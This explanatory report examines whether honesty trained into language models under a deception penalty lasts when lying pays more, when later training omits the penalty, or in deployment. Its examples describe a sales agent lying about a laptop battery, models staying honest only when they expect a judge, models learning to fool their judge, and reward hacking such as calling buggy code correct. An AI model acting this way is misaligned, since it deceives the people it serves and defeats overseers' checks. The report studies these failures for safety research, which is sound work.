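# Does honesty learned under a penalty last when lying pays more or the penalty is gone?

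## Honesty penalties and the ways they stop applying

An honesty penalty is an amount that developers subtract from a language model's training reward when a judge finds that a response is a lie or otherwise deceptive. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn much of their behavior through reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each response a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the reward depends only on finishing a task, and lying finishes it more often than telling the truth, training will favor lying unless developers add a large enough penalty.

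The penalty may not always deter lying, though. The reward for the task may grow after the developers set the penalty, a later round of training may leave the penalty out, and no penalty applies in deployment (ordinary use by customers). Persistence means that the model stays honest after such a change, and relapse means that it starts lying again. Which to expect depends on why the model was honest under the penalty, and we can't tell that from its behavior during that time.

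### How reinforcement learning changes a model

Given a prompt, a language model in effect assigns a probability to every possible response and samples one. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual training loop. The model samples a response to a prompt, and the training program scores the whole response. The program then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities) to make responses with good scores more likely, and repeats this with the next prompt. The model learns only from responses it samples, so a response it never produces has no effect on training, even if it would have scored well.

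A good score compared with what? Algorithms differ on this, and the one that matters most for honesty research is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and measures each against the group. If the rewards in a group are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

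Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used groups of 8 and did not divide by the standard deviation, which is a common variant. When every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the training signal fades.

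Most versions of the method also have room for a KL anchor, a term that charges the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood when the run began. Training then maximizes

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where the KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of policy probability divided by reference probability. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy makes likely what the reference model makes unlikely. The coefficient β sets the price: a large β keeps the model near its starting point, a small one lets it chase reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the anchor's purpose as keeping the model from gaming its reward, but notes that recent work sometimes omits it, and Lambert reports that many training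 setups for reasoning models switch it off entirely. The anchor has no preference for honesty as such. It protects whatever the reference model does.

A weak KL anchor does little to preserve honesty when profit is the only reward. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to haggle over groceries, and rewarded it according to its share of the gap between the buyer's highest price and the seller's lowest. The seller knew both limits, while the buyer knew only its own. A second model rated the seller's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). After GRPO training, the seller's rating was 0.44 points lower than the untrained model's on the same scenarios. A related algorithm, CISPO, lowered it by 0.72. Neither run rewarded deception, and both used a KL anchor. The anchor's coefficient was only 0.001,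 compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, so the result does not show what a strong anchor would have done.

### What counts as a lie

A model lies when it asserts something it has reason to believe is false. A model that repeats a misconception from its training data is wrong but may still be honest, so a test of lying must establish what the model believes.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) identify lies by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. They ask a factual question neutrally three times, adding two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief; otherwise, the researchers treat the model as having no belief on the matter and so unable to lie about it. A separate prompt then gives the model a motive to say something else. A lie is a statement made under that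 pressure that contradicts the model's belief, whether or not the belief is true. Across 27 models, more training compute was associated with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty (−0.60).

Other researchers define lying slightly differently. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) distinguish lying from hallucination, in which a model produces falsehoods unintentionally. Their typical liar is a sales agent that knows its product's weaknesses and misleads customers about them to sell more. *Telling FIBS* (2026) sets intent aside and looks only for "knowing falsehoods". It acknowledges that belief is hard to establish in general, but accepts several kinds of evidence for it. One is that the model predicts a body of training text well when it could not do so without having absorbed the fact. "Belief" is a working term in all of these papers. Miceli-Barone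 and colleagues say explicitly that they use words like "lying" and "honesty" metaphorically, and the argument about penalties does not depend on taking these terms literally.

Misleading someone without a false statement is a harder case. The benchmark of Ren and colleagues ignores omissions, whereas the bargaining judge gave a 1 out of 4 to a seller that misled without technically lying. Training with a penalty discourages only what the judge counts as deceptive.

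### The penalized reward and three ways it can change

The penalized reward for a response is

R = T − λ · D

Here T is the reward for completing the task by any means, D is the judge's deception score (for example, 0 for an honest response and 1 for a lie), and λ sets the size of the penalty for a lie. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) combined task success and a deception penalty in this way.

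Suppose an agent sells refurbished laptops, and its instructions include the fact that one model's battery dies after an hour. When customers ask how long the battery lasts, 40 percent buy after the honest answer and 70 percent buy after the agent replies "all day". Each sale earns a task reward of 1, so without a penalty the honest answer earns 0.4 on average and the lie earns 0.7. In this report, "stakes" means the extra task reward that a successful lie earns over an honest answer, which is 0.3 in this example. With λ = 0.5, the lie's average drops to 0.2, so the honest answer earns more.

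Rewards in a single group can differ from these averages. For example, GRPO might sample four replies: an honest one that sells (1), an honest one that doesn't (0), a lie that sells (0.5) and a lie that doesn't (−0.5). The mean is 0.25. The lie that sells scores above the mean, so training on this group makes it a little more likely and makes the honest reply that doesn't sell less likely. The penalty discourages lying only on average, over many groups. It also depends on a competent judge. If the judge catches half of the lies, the average penalty for lying falls to 0.25, the average reward for lying is 0.45, and the agent learns to lie.

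Now the conditions can change in three ways.

A penalty that was large enough can become too small when the stakes rise. If the company triples the commission and leaves λ unchanged, honesty earns 1.2 and lying earns 2.1 − 0.5 = 1.6. The stakes can rise during training, where the new payoffs change the model's weights, or only in a prompt, for instance when the instructions tell a trained agent that this month's bonus depends on one more sale. In the second case, the agent reads about a larger gain, but no reward updates its weights.

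Later training can omit the penalty. Developers usually train a model more than once, and the next round may teach the laptop agent to close deals faster, with λ set to zero. Lying then earns a reward of 0.7 again, compared with 0.4 for honesty.

The penalty also stops applying when the developers deploy the agent. No program computes a reward any more, so the agent loses nothing when it tells a customer "all day."

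Deployment by itself changes no weights. The agent that talks to its first customer is the last version from training, and to the same prompt it gives the same responses with the same probabilities. If it lies more than it did in training, something in the new prompts must differ from the old ones and the model must respond to the difference. Even a tiny rate of lying adds up, of course: at one lie per thousand conversations, a million conversations contain about a thousand lies, with no relapse at all. Later training does change the weights, so there a model can learn to lie afresh, including on prompts where it was honest before. (If developers feed customer conversations back into training, that is later training too.)

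### Three explanations of lasting honesty

If the laptop agent stays honest after one of these changes, it may have a stable disposition, meaning a tendency to be honest across contexts whether or not honesty is rewarded there. Developers want to produce this kind of disposition.

The model may also stay honest because honesty is still rewarded more than lying. In the simplest case, the penalty still applies and outweighs the gain from lying, so training continues to favor the honest answer, and the model doesn't need to represent payoffs at all. In a more worrying case, which researchers call reward-seeking, the model bases its behavior on what it believes its grader rewards. Such a model would tell the truth about the battery whenever it believed a judge was watching. The result is context-bound suppression, meaning that the model is honest only where it meets or expects the conditions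 under which lying was penalized.

The remaining possibility is exploration collapse. Penalized training may have made lying so rare that the model hardly ever samples a lie, and without sampled lies, training cannot reinforce lying even though it now earns more reward. If the agent lies once in a thousand replies, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight replies contains a lie. The other groups still allow comparisons between honest replies that led to a sale and honest replies that didn't, but they provide no information about lying. In Bottman and Oblomkov's formula for GRPO, the expected push from a prompt toward or away from honesty is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the probability of the honest answer. This factor is 0.25 at h = 0.5 and about 0.001 at h = 0.999.

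The explanations predict different things once conditions change.

| Explanation | Stakes rise | Later training omits the penalty | Deployment without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable disposition | Honesty holds, though training that pays for the occasional lie may wear it down | Honesty holds at first, with the same risk of erosion | Honesty holds, in unfamiliar settings too |
| Honesty that still pays | Relapse once the gain exceeds the expected cost | Relapse, if lying now earns more | Honesty where the model expects a penalty, relapse where it doesn't |
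| Exploration collapse | In training, honesty holds until the model happens to sample lies that pay, then relapse | The same | Honesty on prompts like those in training, no prediction for others |

The top and bottom rows look alike in the middle columns, and both explanations could be true, since a stable disposition could be what makes lies rare. Exploration collapse adds the claim that training fails to undo the honesty because feedback is missing. An experimenter can test this by putting a few successful lies into the training data, which should cause a relapse. A stable disposition, unlike exploration collapse, should produce honesty even in settings where no one ever penalized a lie.

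None of this shows up during penalized training. While the penalty holds, an honest agent, a reward-seeking agent, and an agent that has almost stopped sampling anything but the honest answer all answer honestly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, a model that pursues the grader's approval acts just like one that pursues the developers' intention, so training has nothing to penalize. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds other motives that fit a training process equally well, from wanting reward itself to a patchwork of narrow habits. For the laptop agent, one such habit might be to recite the battery figure whenever a customer mentions batteries, which would not help with a question about the screen. More training under the same penalty would not separate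 these cases, so something about the payoff, or what the model believes about it, has to change.

### Reward hacking as a stand-in for lying

Much of the evidence on whether trained honesty lasts comes from experiments on related subjects. Some are about reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Others are about alignment in general, such as whether a model still refuses harmful requests after further training on something else.

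Reward hacking is a fair stand-in for lying when the exploit is a claim the model has reason to know is false. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments are close to ideal examples. They ask a model whether a short program is correct. The model can answer that the program has a bug and supply an input on which it fails, which a test can confirm, or it can answer that the program is correct, which the grader rewards without checking. Calling a buggy program correct both exploits the grader and misinforms the user. A model that pads its essays because the grader favors length also exploits a flaw, but it asserts nothing false, so whether the padding persists is little evidence about lying. Tampering with a test file is an intermediate case that becomes a lie when the model reports that the tests passed, if not before.

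How well evidence about other misbehavior substitutes for evidence about lying also depends on the question. GRPO works with probabilities and rewards and doesn't treat lies separately, so findings about lost exploration or about rewards that change during training should carry over from other rewarded misbehavior fairly well. Findings about stable dispositions carry over less safely, because a model may have learned honesty from far more varied material than it learned to leave test files alone. The two habits are probably related, though, since Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behavior on unrelated prompts. Evidence about refusals is an even weaker substitute. A sales agent's later training might reward lies every day but never reward helping with a crime, so the agent could lose its honesty and still refuse criminal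 requests.

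## What theory predicts when stakes rise or the penalty goes

Call the stakes g, the probability that the judge detects a lie q, and the penalty for a detected lie λ. If an honest answer earns an average task reward of T, a lie earns T + g and loses λ with probability q, so its average reward is T + g − qλ. Lying therefore pays when

g > qλ

The laptop agent met this condition when the judge caught only half of its lies, because it could gain 0.3 from a lie and the expected penalty was 0.25.

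The expected penalty for a lie is fixed, but the gain g from lying can grow without limit. With a hit rate of q = 0.8 and a penalty of λ = 2, the expected penalty is 1.6, so it deters only lies that gain less than that. Doubling λ raises this threshold to 3.2, but lies that gain more are still worthwhile. Detection matters as much as the size of the penalty. If the model learns to lie more subtly and the judge's hit rate falls from 80 to 40 percent, the threshold halves. False alarms lower it further. If the judge also flags honest answers, with probability f, then honesty carries an expected penalty too, and the model does better by lying when g > (q − f)λ. Once developers drop the penalty, the model does better by lying whenever g is positive.

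All this describes a policy that only maximizes reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best such policy puts all of its probability on the highest-scoring response. In theory, then, the rate of lying jumps from 0 to 100 percent as g passes qλ. In actual training, the model makes this switch only if it samples enough lies to learn how much reward they bring, so relapse may come late or not at all.

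### The lying condition with a KL anchor

A KL anchor replaces the jump with a gradual rise. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity (2026)* derives the policy that maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence. For every response y, the best policy satisfies

log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + R(y)/β + c

where π_ref is the reference model, R(y) is the average reward of the response, and c is the same for all responses to a prompt. Suppose for simplicity that all lies earn the same average reward, and all honest answers do too. Writing the equation once for lying and once for honesty and subtracting removes c, and the difference in reward is g − qλ. The result is

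odds of lying = reference model's odds of lying × exp((g − qλ)/β)

where the odds are the probability of lying divided by the probability of honesty. Physicists know this exponential form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity (2026)* notes that research on language models largely rediscovered it.

Suppose the reference model lies 10 percent of the time, which makes its odds of lying 1 to 9, and that q is still 0.8 and λ is still 2. With β = 0.2 and stakes of 1, the exponent is (1 − 1.6)/0.2 = −3. This divides the odds by about 20, so the trained model lies 0.6 percent of the time. At stakes of 2, the exponent is +2 and the model lies 45 percent of the time. At stakes of 1 with no penalty, the exponent is 5 and the model lies 94 percent of the time. The other columns show the same calculation for a weaker and a stronger anchor.

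| Conditions | β = 0.04 | β = 0.2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty applies, g = 1 | under 0.001% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| Penalty applies, g = 2 | over 99.9% | 45% | 14% |
| No penalty, g = 1, original reference model | over 99.9% | 94% | 23% |
| No penalty, g = 1, penalized model as the new reference | over 99.9% | 45% | 14% |

The model behaves almost like a pure maximizer with the weakest anchor. With the strongest, it lies less often once the penalty is removed, but it also learns less honesty under the penalty, when 5.7 percent of its answers are still lies.

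### What the anchor preserves

The 94 percent figure assumes that the later run uses the original model as its reference. In that case, the model at the optimum lies exactly as often as it would have if no one had ever penalized it, because the formula contains only the reference model and the current rewards.

However, *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm (2025)* notes that developers usually anchor a run to the model it starts from. If that is the penalized model, the reference odds of lying are 1 to 181 instead of 1 to 9. Removing the penalty at g = 1 then raises lying to 45 percent of answers, which is less than half the earlier figure but still far above the 0.6 percent under the penalty.

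Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as a prior belief and exp(R/β) as evidence that updates it. On this view, going back to the original reference discards the evidence from the penalized run. If the penalized model is the reference instead, that evidence remains and the new rewards have to outweigh it.

By the same arithmetic, the effects of repeated honesty training add up. With β = 0.2 and g = 1, each penalized run subtracts 3 from the log-odds of lying and each run without a penalty adds 5, if each run uses the previous model as its reference. After three penalized runs, one run without the penalty would leave lying at 0.2 percent, a second would raise it to 23 percent, and a third to 98 percent. With a larger penalty, λ = 3 instead of 2, a single penalized run would hold lying to 1.5 percent after the first run without a penalty.

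So the anchor can make honesty persist, but only in a limited way. During the later run, the model might appear to have a stable disposition when in fact a term in the training objective penalizes it for changing. This protection weakens each time developers reset the reference, and it disappears if they turn the anchor off, as Lambert reports many do for reasoning models.

Even with the anchor on, training may not reach the ideal distribution that the formula describes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning (2026)* considers a model that cannot represent this distribution exactly. It predicts that when β is small, training tends to concentrate the model's probability on a few high-reward responses and lose much of the reference model's variety. Training with an anchor is therefore weak evidence that a model's earlier honesty has survived.

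### Potential-based shaping

Developers can remove some additions to a reward without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified such a class while studying reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards that guide a learner toward a goal. They assign a number Φ, called the potential, to every state the learner can be in. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

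F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at its goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the rider can go back and forth forever, gaining a point each time. Researchers who trained a simulated bicycle in 1998 saw something like this, with the agent circling its starting point. If the 3 points are instead a difference in potential, a step back loses 3 extra points, and going forward and back loses 2 points overall. Over any complete route, the added terms cancel except at the two ends, so they cannot change which route is best.

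An honesty bonus of this form would be harmless to remove but useless as a deterrent. Suppose the laptop agent receives 0.5 for entering the state "the customer knows the truth about the battery". With a potential of zero at the end of the conversation and no discounting, it loses the 0.5 when the conversation ends, so lying is still worth 0.3 more than honesty. A penalty that works has to change which answer earns the most, and removing it makes the original answer the best one again. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward (apart from rescaling the original) may change the best policy.

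Potential-based shaping still affects how learning proceeds. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that for learners that estimate the value of each action, such shaping has the same effect as changing their starting estimates. It gives the learner a head start without changing what it eventually learns. Similarly, an honesty penalty that developers later remove would affect where the next run begins but not the behavior it ends with, if that run went on long enough and explored enough.

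### A penalty compared with a constraint

Developers could instead set a limit on lying and require training to meet it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for this whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. They point out that a penalty coefficient sets only how much a violation counts against task performance, so how often the model breaks the requirement also depends on everything else in the reward.

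One common way to impose a limit is to adjust λ during training. After each step, the program raises λ if the measured violation is above the limit and lowers it, to no less than zero, if the violation is below. Suppose developers want the example model to lie at most 1 percent of the time, with β = 0.2 and q = 0.8 as before. The λ needed is about 1.85 at stakes of 1, 3.1 at stakes of 2, and 4.35 at stakes of 3. A fixed penalty of 2 is enough only at stakes of 1, while the adaptive rule would move λ toward the right value in each case.

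Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed penalty coefficients with an adaptive method on a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70 percent. None of the fixed coefficients they tried hit the target, while the adaptive method did so across a broad range of settings. They also argue that stated limits make developers more accountable, because relaxing a limit visibly changes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient can pass for routine tuning.

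A constraint on lying can keep it in check as the stakes rise during training, as long as the constraint remains in force and the judge can still measure lying. It offers no such protection afterwards. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a model may satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data. A later training run without the constraint also lacks the rising λ that enforced it.

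### Conduct with a price and conduct learned from experience

Penalties and adaptive constraints both work by changing the reward. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, ask whether it matters how an agent turns experience of rewards into behavior. Their agent chooses between a task action, which completes its assignment, and a conduct action, which follows a rule. In their example, an assistant gets a request to share a sensitive document. The same scheme fits a sales agent, with lying to make a sale as the task action and telling the truth as the conduct action.

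In the underlying evolutionary model, many copies of an agent face the same situation, and the environment rewards either the task action or the conduct action, the same one for every copy. Copies that took the rewarded action multiply, and the rest disappear. Suppose the environment rewards the task action 80 percent of the time. A single copy does best by always taking it, but a population of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards the conduct action. In the long run, the population grows fastest if 80 percent of its members take the task action and 20 percent the conduct action, even though the average member earns a reward only 68 percent of the time. More generally, the fastest-growing population takes each action as often as the environment rewards it. If people never reward the task action in a given situation, the population grows fastest when no members take it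 there.

Brennan and colleagues first consider an agent with fixed weights, which they call the fixed linear policy. The logarithm of its odds of taking the task action is

θ_T · (task stakes) − θ_C · (importance of the rule)

This is the same as the KL-anchored lying formula, with a reference model that picks each action half the time. If θ_T is positive, high enough stakes make the task action almost certain, no matter how important the rule is.

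Brennan and colleagues simulated 144 situations, combining 12 levels of task stakes with 12 levels of rule importance, both ranging from 0.25 to 3. People never rewarded the task action when the rule's importance was 2 or more. The best-fitting weights were 2.18 for the stakes and 2.98 for the rule. For a rule of importance 2.5, these weights give the task action a probability of about 4 percent at stakes of 2 and 29 percent at stakes of 3. The probability passes 50 percent at stakes of 3.4, which they call the "price" of the situation. Setting θ_T, the weight on stakes, to zero would remove this threshold, but the agent would then never take the task action more than half the time, even where people nearly always want it. When they tried this, the loss of growth compared with the ideal rose from 0.074 to 0.32 natural-log units per generation.

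Their alternative, the learned policy, keeps two counts for each situation: the number of times the agent has met it, n, and the number of those in which the environment rewarded the task action, k. It takes the task action with probability

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

where a and b stand for a few imaginary observations that give the agent a starting opinion. The size of the stakes appears nowhere. With a = b = 1 and 139 encounters in which only conduct earned a reward, the probability is about 0.7 percent, whether the task is worth 1 or 3.

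An evaluator could distinguish the two kinds of agent by raising the stakes while keeping the rule and the agent's history the same. An agent with fixed weights breaks the rule more often as the stakes rise, while an agent with a learned policy does not. Brennan and colleagues add that when the stakes exceed any the agent has met, its behavior depends on how it classifies the situation. If it treats the situation as similar to earlier ones in which only conduct earned a reward, it should remain reliable. If it treats the situation as wholly new, it falls back on its starting opinion, which in this example is a 50 percent chance of breaking the rule.

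### How long learned conduct lasts

Indifference to the size of the stakes doesn't make the learned policy permanent. Brennan and colleagues put their agent into what they call a sandbox, where an automatic scorer rewards the task action every time, much as a later training run might pay for sales and ignore lies. After n_H encounters that rewarded conduct and n in the sandbox, the probability of the task action is

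(a + n) / (a + b + n_H + n)

With equal starting counts, this reaches one half when n equals n_H, so the agent needs as much contrary experience to reverse its behavior as it needed to form it.

The first violation comes long before lying becomes the agent's usual behavior. If an evaluator checks one decision per encounter, and a = b = 1, a violation becomes more likely than not after 4 sandbox encounters for an agent with 10 earlier ones, after 12 for an agent with 100, and after 37 for an agent with 1,000. This waiting time grows only with the square root of the earlier experience, because the chance of a violation rises by roughly 1/n_H with each encounter and accumulates to about n²/(2n_H) after n encounters. Deploying many copies shortens the wait. With 100 copies and enough earlier experience, the first violation is expected in about a tenth of the time. An agent that still seems reliably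 honest may therefore have already begun to lie occasionally.

These results assume that the agent never forgets. Brennan and colleagues also consider a learner with finite memory, which after each encounter moves its probability a fixed fraction of the way toward the latest result. If the fraction is one tenth, seven sandbox encounters are enough to reverse its behavior, no matter how many encounters taught it to follow the rule. Forgetting lets the learner follow changing standards, but the learner stays honest only if it keeps returning to an environment that rewards honesty.

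An agent with a perfect memory retains bad training as well as good. If it starts in the sandbox instead, with a = b = 1, it takes the task action with probability 0.67 after one encounter and 0.99 after 100. It then needs about as many encounters with people to undo the habit.

### The case for and against a built-in prohibition

If experience can always wear honesty down, one option is to rule lying out from the start. Brennan and colleagues study this by giving the agent increasingly strong starting opinions. Ten thousand imaginary observations in favor of conduct make the task action very unlikely and slow to return, and an infinite number effectively prohibits it. They also try an agent that starts out 99 percent certain that the environment never rewards the task action in the relevant situation.

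| Starting opinion | Expected violations in 139 encounters, if the rule has no exceptions | Sandbox encounters needed for reversal, after 100 that rewarded conduct | Chance that 100 copies survive 139 encounters, if the rule is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.5 | 100 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 imaginary observations | 0.014 | 10,099 | 0.001 |
| 99% certainty | 0.010 | 100 | 0.04 |
| Prohibition | 0 | never | 0.001 |

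The argument for a prohibition is strongest when one violation can end the deployment, for instance because a regulator steps in. An agent with any finite number of imaginary observations will break the rule if it faces the choice often enough. If 100 copies with the 10,000 imaginary observations face the choice 139 times each, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one breaks the rule. A single agent that starts out 99 percent certain has about a 99 percent chance of never breaking the rule, but the chance that none of 100 copies ever breaks it is about 37 percent.

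In the sandbox, the 99 percent certainty holds up worst relative to how safe it looks beforehand. It prevents violations about as well as 10,000 imaginary observations do, but a single reward for the task action refutes it, and the agent then learns as though it had never been certain. A comparable language model would stay honest because it assumes that lying never pays. A low rate of lying before the change would not reveal this weakness.

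A prohibition can backfire if the designer is wrong about what people want. If people do want the task action 5 percent of the time, a population that never takes it dies out after 20 encounters on average. A ban on false statements could similarly backfire if it kept a model from writing fiction or playing a bluffing game. This extinction results from harsh selection, though. In a variant where an agent that wrongly refuses a task still leaves half as many copies, always following the rule is best as long as people reward the task action no more than half of the time. An agent could then always refuse while the evidence supports the rule and change its behavior if the evidence changes. Brennan and colleagues conclude that a designer should prohibit an action only in situations where violations are harmful and the right conduct is well established.

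A prohibition is hard to train into a language model. Korbak and colleagues describe a target distribution that multiplies the probability of every forbidden response by zero. No later reward could raise that probability, since zero times any factor is zero. But an ordinary language model gives every response some positive probability, so training toward this target only makes forbidden responses very rare. Written instructions have a similar limitation. Brennan and colleagues accept that a rule outranking the user's request resembles a prohibition, but by their definition it is one only if the model has zero probability of breaking it.

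### Small networks with and without replay

The learned policy is a counting rule, and neural networks don't keep counts, so Brennan and colleagues trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, in the same 144 situations. Each network took the task stakes and the importance of the rule as inputs and output the probability of taking the task action. Some networks were trained to predict which action the environment would reward. The others were trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes the network's own rewarded actions more likely.

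The researchers also varied replay, meaning the reuse of earlier observations. Each update used only the newest observation without replay, and every observation since the start of training with full replay. All networks spent 20,000 generations in the environment with human rewards (about 139 encounters per situation), then 3,000 in the sandbox (about 21 per situation).

Replay greatly reduced rule violations. In the situations where people never rewarded the task action, the predicting network with full replay violated the rule 12 percent of the time at the end of the sandbox phase, close to the counting rule's 13 percent. Without replay, its violations passed 97 percent after only 3.5 sandbox encounters per situation. The REINFORCE network kept following the rule at least 99.99 percent of the time with full replay, but without replay it took the task action every time after 10 encounters.

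That last result is less reassuring than it looks, because about 87 percent of the stored observations at the end of the sandbox phase still came from the earlier environment. A network that maximizes reward over the whole record would therefore still follow the rule. It would presumably have stopped following it once most of the observations came from the sandbox.

The experiments also showed, as predicted, that a longer first phase delayed reversal in the predicting network with full replay. After about 14, 139 and 1,389 first-phase encounters per situation, the network took 15, 129 and 1,197 sandbox encounters to reverse. Its typical first violation came after 6, 16 and 48 sandbox encounters. Without replay, the network reversed after one encounter, however long the first phase had lasted.

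Raising the stakes led networks to break the rule even without further training. Brennan and colleagues tested them at stakes of 6, twice the largest value in training, with a rule that people had never wanted broken. The predicting networks took the task action, breaking the rule, with an average probability of 8 or 9 percent. The REINFORCE networks had followed the rule with certainty at every stake they trained on, but now took the task action with a probability of 83 percent without replay and 69 percent with it. Replay had preserved the behavior within the training range but did not ensure it at higher stakes. Another predicting network, trained without replay, received an extra input that marked the situations where the rule was absolute. It broke the rule more often than the other predicting networks, at an average rate of 43 percent, though the rate ranged from 13 to 96 percent across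 five repetitions.

### From small networks to language models

REINFORCE is closer than the predicting networks to the reinforcement learning that developers use on language models, and a later training run with no honesty prompts resembles training without replay. By that analogy, theory would predict a fast relapse into lying once the penalty is gone. But the analogy gives no timescale, because no one knows how many training steps on a large pretrained model correspond to one encounter for a network with two small layers.

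Brennan and colleagues' counting rule and predicting networks also get different feedback from a language model trained with GRPO. They learn which action the environment rewarded, whichever one they took, while the language model learns only from the responses it samples. The counting rule also keeps each situation separate, while a language model uses the same weights for all prompts. So training on sales conversations could erode its honesty about medical questions, or honesty training elsewhere could protect its answers to customers, and the counting rule can't be used to predict which would happen.

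Brennan and colleagues' model also assumes that the environment observes conduct accurately and that the agent cannot influence the verdict. This is a serious limitation when the conduct is lying, because an agent may become better at deceiving its judge. That lowers q, and the lying condition then favors lies even though neither the stakes nor the penalty has changed. The model also gives the agent only two options, whereas a real sales agent could decline to answer or refer the customer to the manufacturer.

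Language models also don't necessarily have a set payoff at which they start lying, as the fixed linear policy does. Brennan and colleagues note that a single reward score learned from human judgments can still encode different trade-offs for different situations, and the reference model may too. They propose, but have not run, an experiment on an open-weight language model that would vary the stakes, the amount of honesty training and the use of replay. One version would anchor later training to the model that had already learned the rule. They expect a stronger anchor to slow the relapse, as the KL formula also implies, but caution that an anchor is not the same as a strong starting opinion.

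## How lost exploration can look like lasting honesty

If the laptop agent stays honest through further training without the penalty, the reason may be exploration collapse. How long this honesty lasts depends partly on how rare the agent's lies have become.

### Why a rare lie returns slowly

A softmax policy gives each response a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. (Language models do this one word fragment at a time, but the argument is the same for whole responses.) If training follows the gradient of the average reward, each step changes the score of a response y by

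η · p(y) · (R(y) − average reward)

where η is the learning rate and p(y) is the current probability of the response.

Suppose the agent either lies, with probability ε, or answers honestly, and a lie now earns g more. Each step then raises the lie's score by ηgε(1 − ε) and lowers the honest answer's score by the same amount. Turning scores back into probabilities brings in ε a second time, because the same rise in score adds less probability to a rare response than to a common one. For small ε,

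change in ε per step ≈ 2ηg · ε²

and therefore

steps until lying is common ≈ 1 / (2ηgε)

If the lying rate is ten times lower, relapse takes about ten times longer.

The rise is also uneven. The lying rate only doubles in the first half of the wait, but it reaches ten times its starting value after 90 percent of the wait. An agent that began with one lie in 1,000 replies would by then lie in one reply in 100, and most of the relapse would happen in the last tenth of the wait. An evaluator who stopped before then would probably conclude that the honesty had lasted.

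This formula describes the average push, as if the model sampled every response in exact proportion to its probability. A real run samples a limited number of responses, and many of its GRPO groups may contain no lie to learn from. The table shows how quickly lies disappear from the samples if the model samples 256 responses per step in groups of eight.

| Current chance of lying, ε | Time until half of replies are lies, in units of 1/(2ηg) | Chance that a group of 8 contains a lie | Chance that a step of 256 contains a lie |
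|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 57% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 108 | 7.7% | 92% |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 0.8% | 23% |
| 0.00001 | 100,022 | 0.008% | 0.26% |

At ε = 0.00001, roughly one step in 390 contains a lie. A run of 400 steps would have about a one in three chance of never sampling one, in which case its outcome would not be evidence of how the model responds when lies pay.

Larger groups help only modestly. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) calculate that a behavior must occur 8.3 percent of the time for at least half of groups of 8 to contain both that behavior and its alternative. For groups of 32, the threshold is 2.1 percent. Doubling the group size roughly halves the threshold, which helps little when a model lies once in 100,000 replies.

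### The collapse law for abstention

The same arithmetic can make a model stop doing something useful. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study models that earn 1 point for a correct answer, lose λ points for a wrong one and get 0 for abstaining (replying "I don't know"). A model maximizes its score by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 82 percent at λ = 4.5. Che and colleagues prove that gradient training can instead push the model toward abstaining on every question, including those it would get right.

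The proof has three main conditions. Answering every question must lose points on average, abstaining must be an action the model samples, and the decision to answer must depend on a limited internal signal that all questions share. Because the signal is shared, losses on hard questions also make the model less willing to answer easy ones. As it answers less, it loses fewer points, so its average reward rises from below zero toward zero. The remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. On a graph, the rising reward looks like steady improvement.

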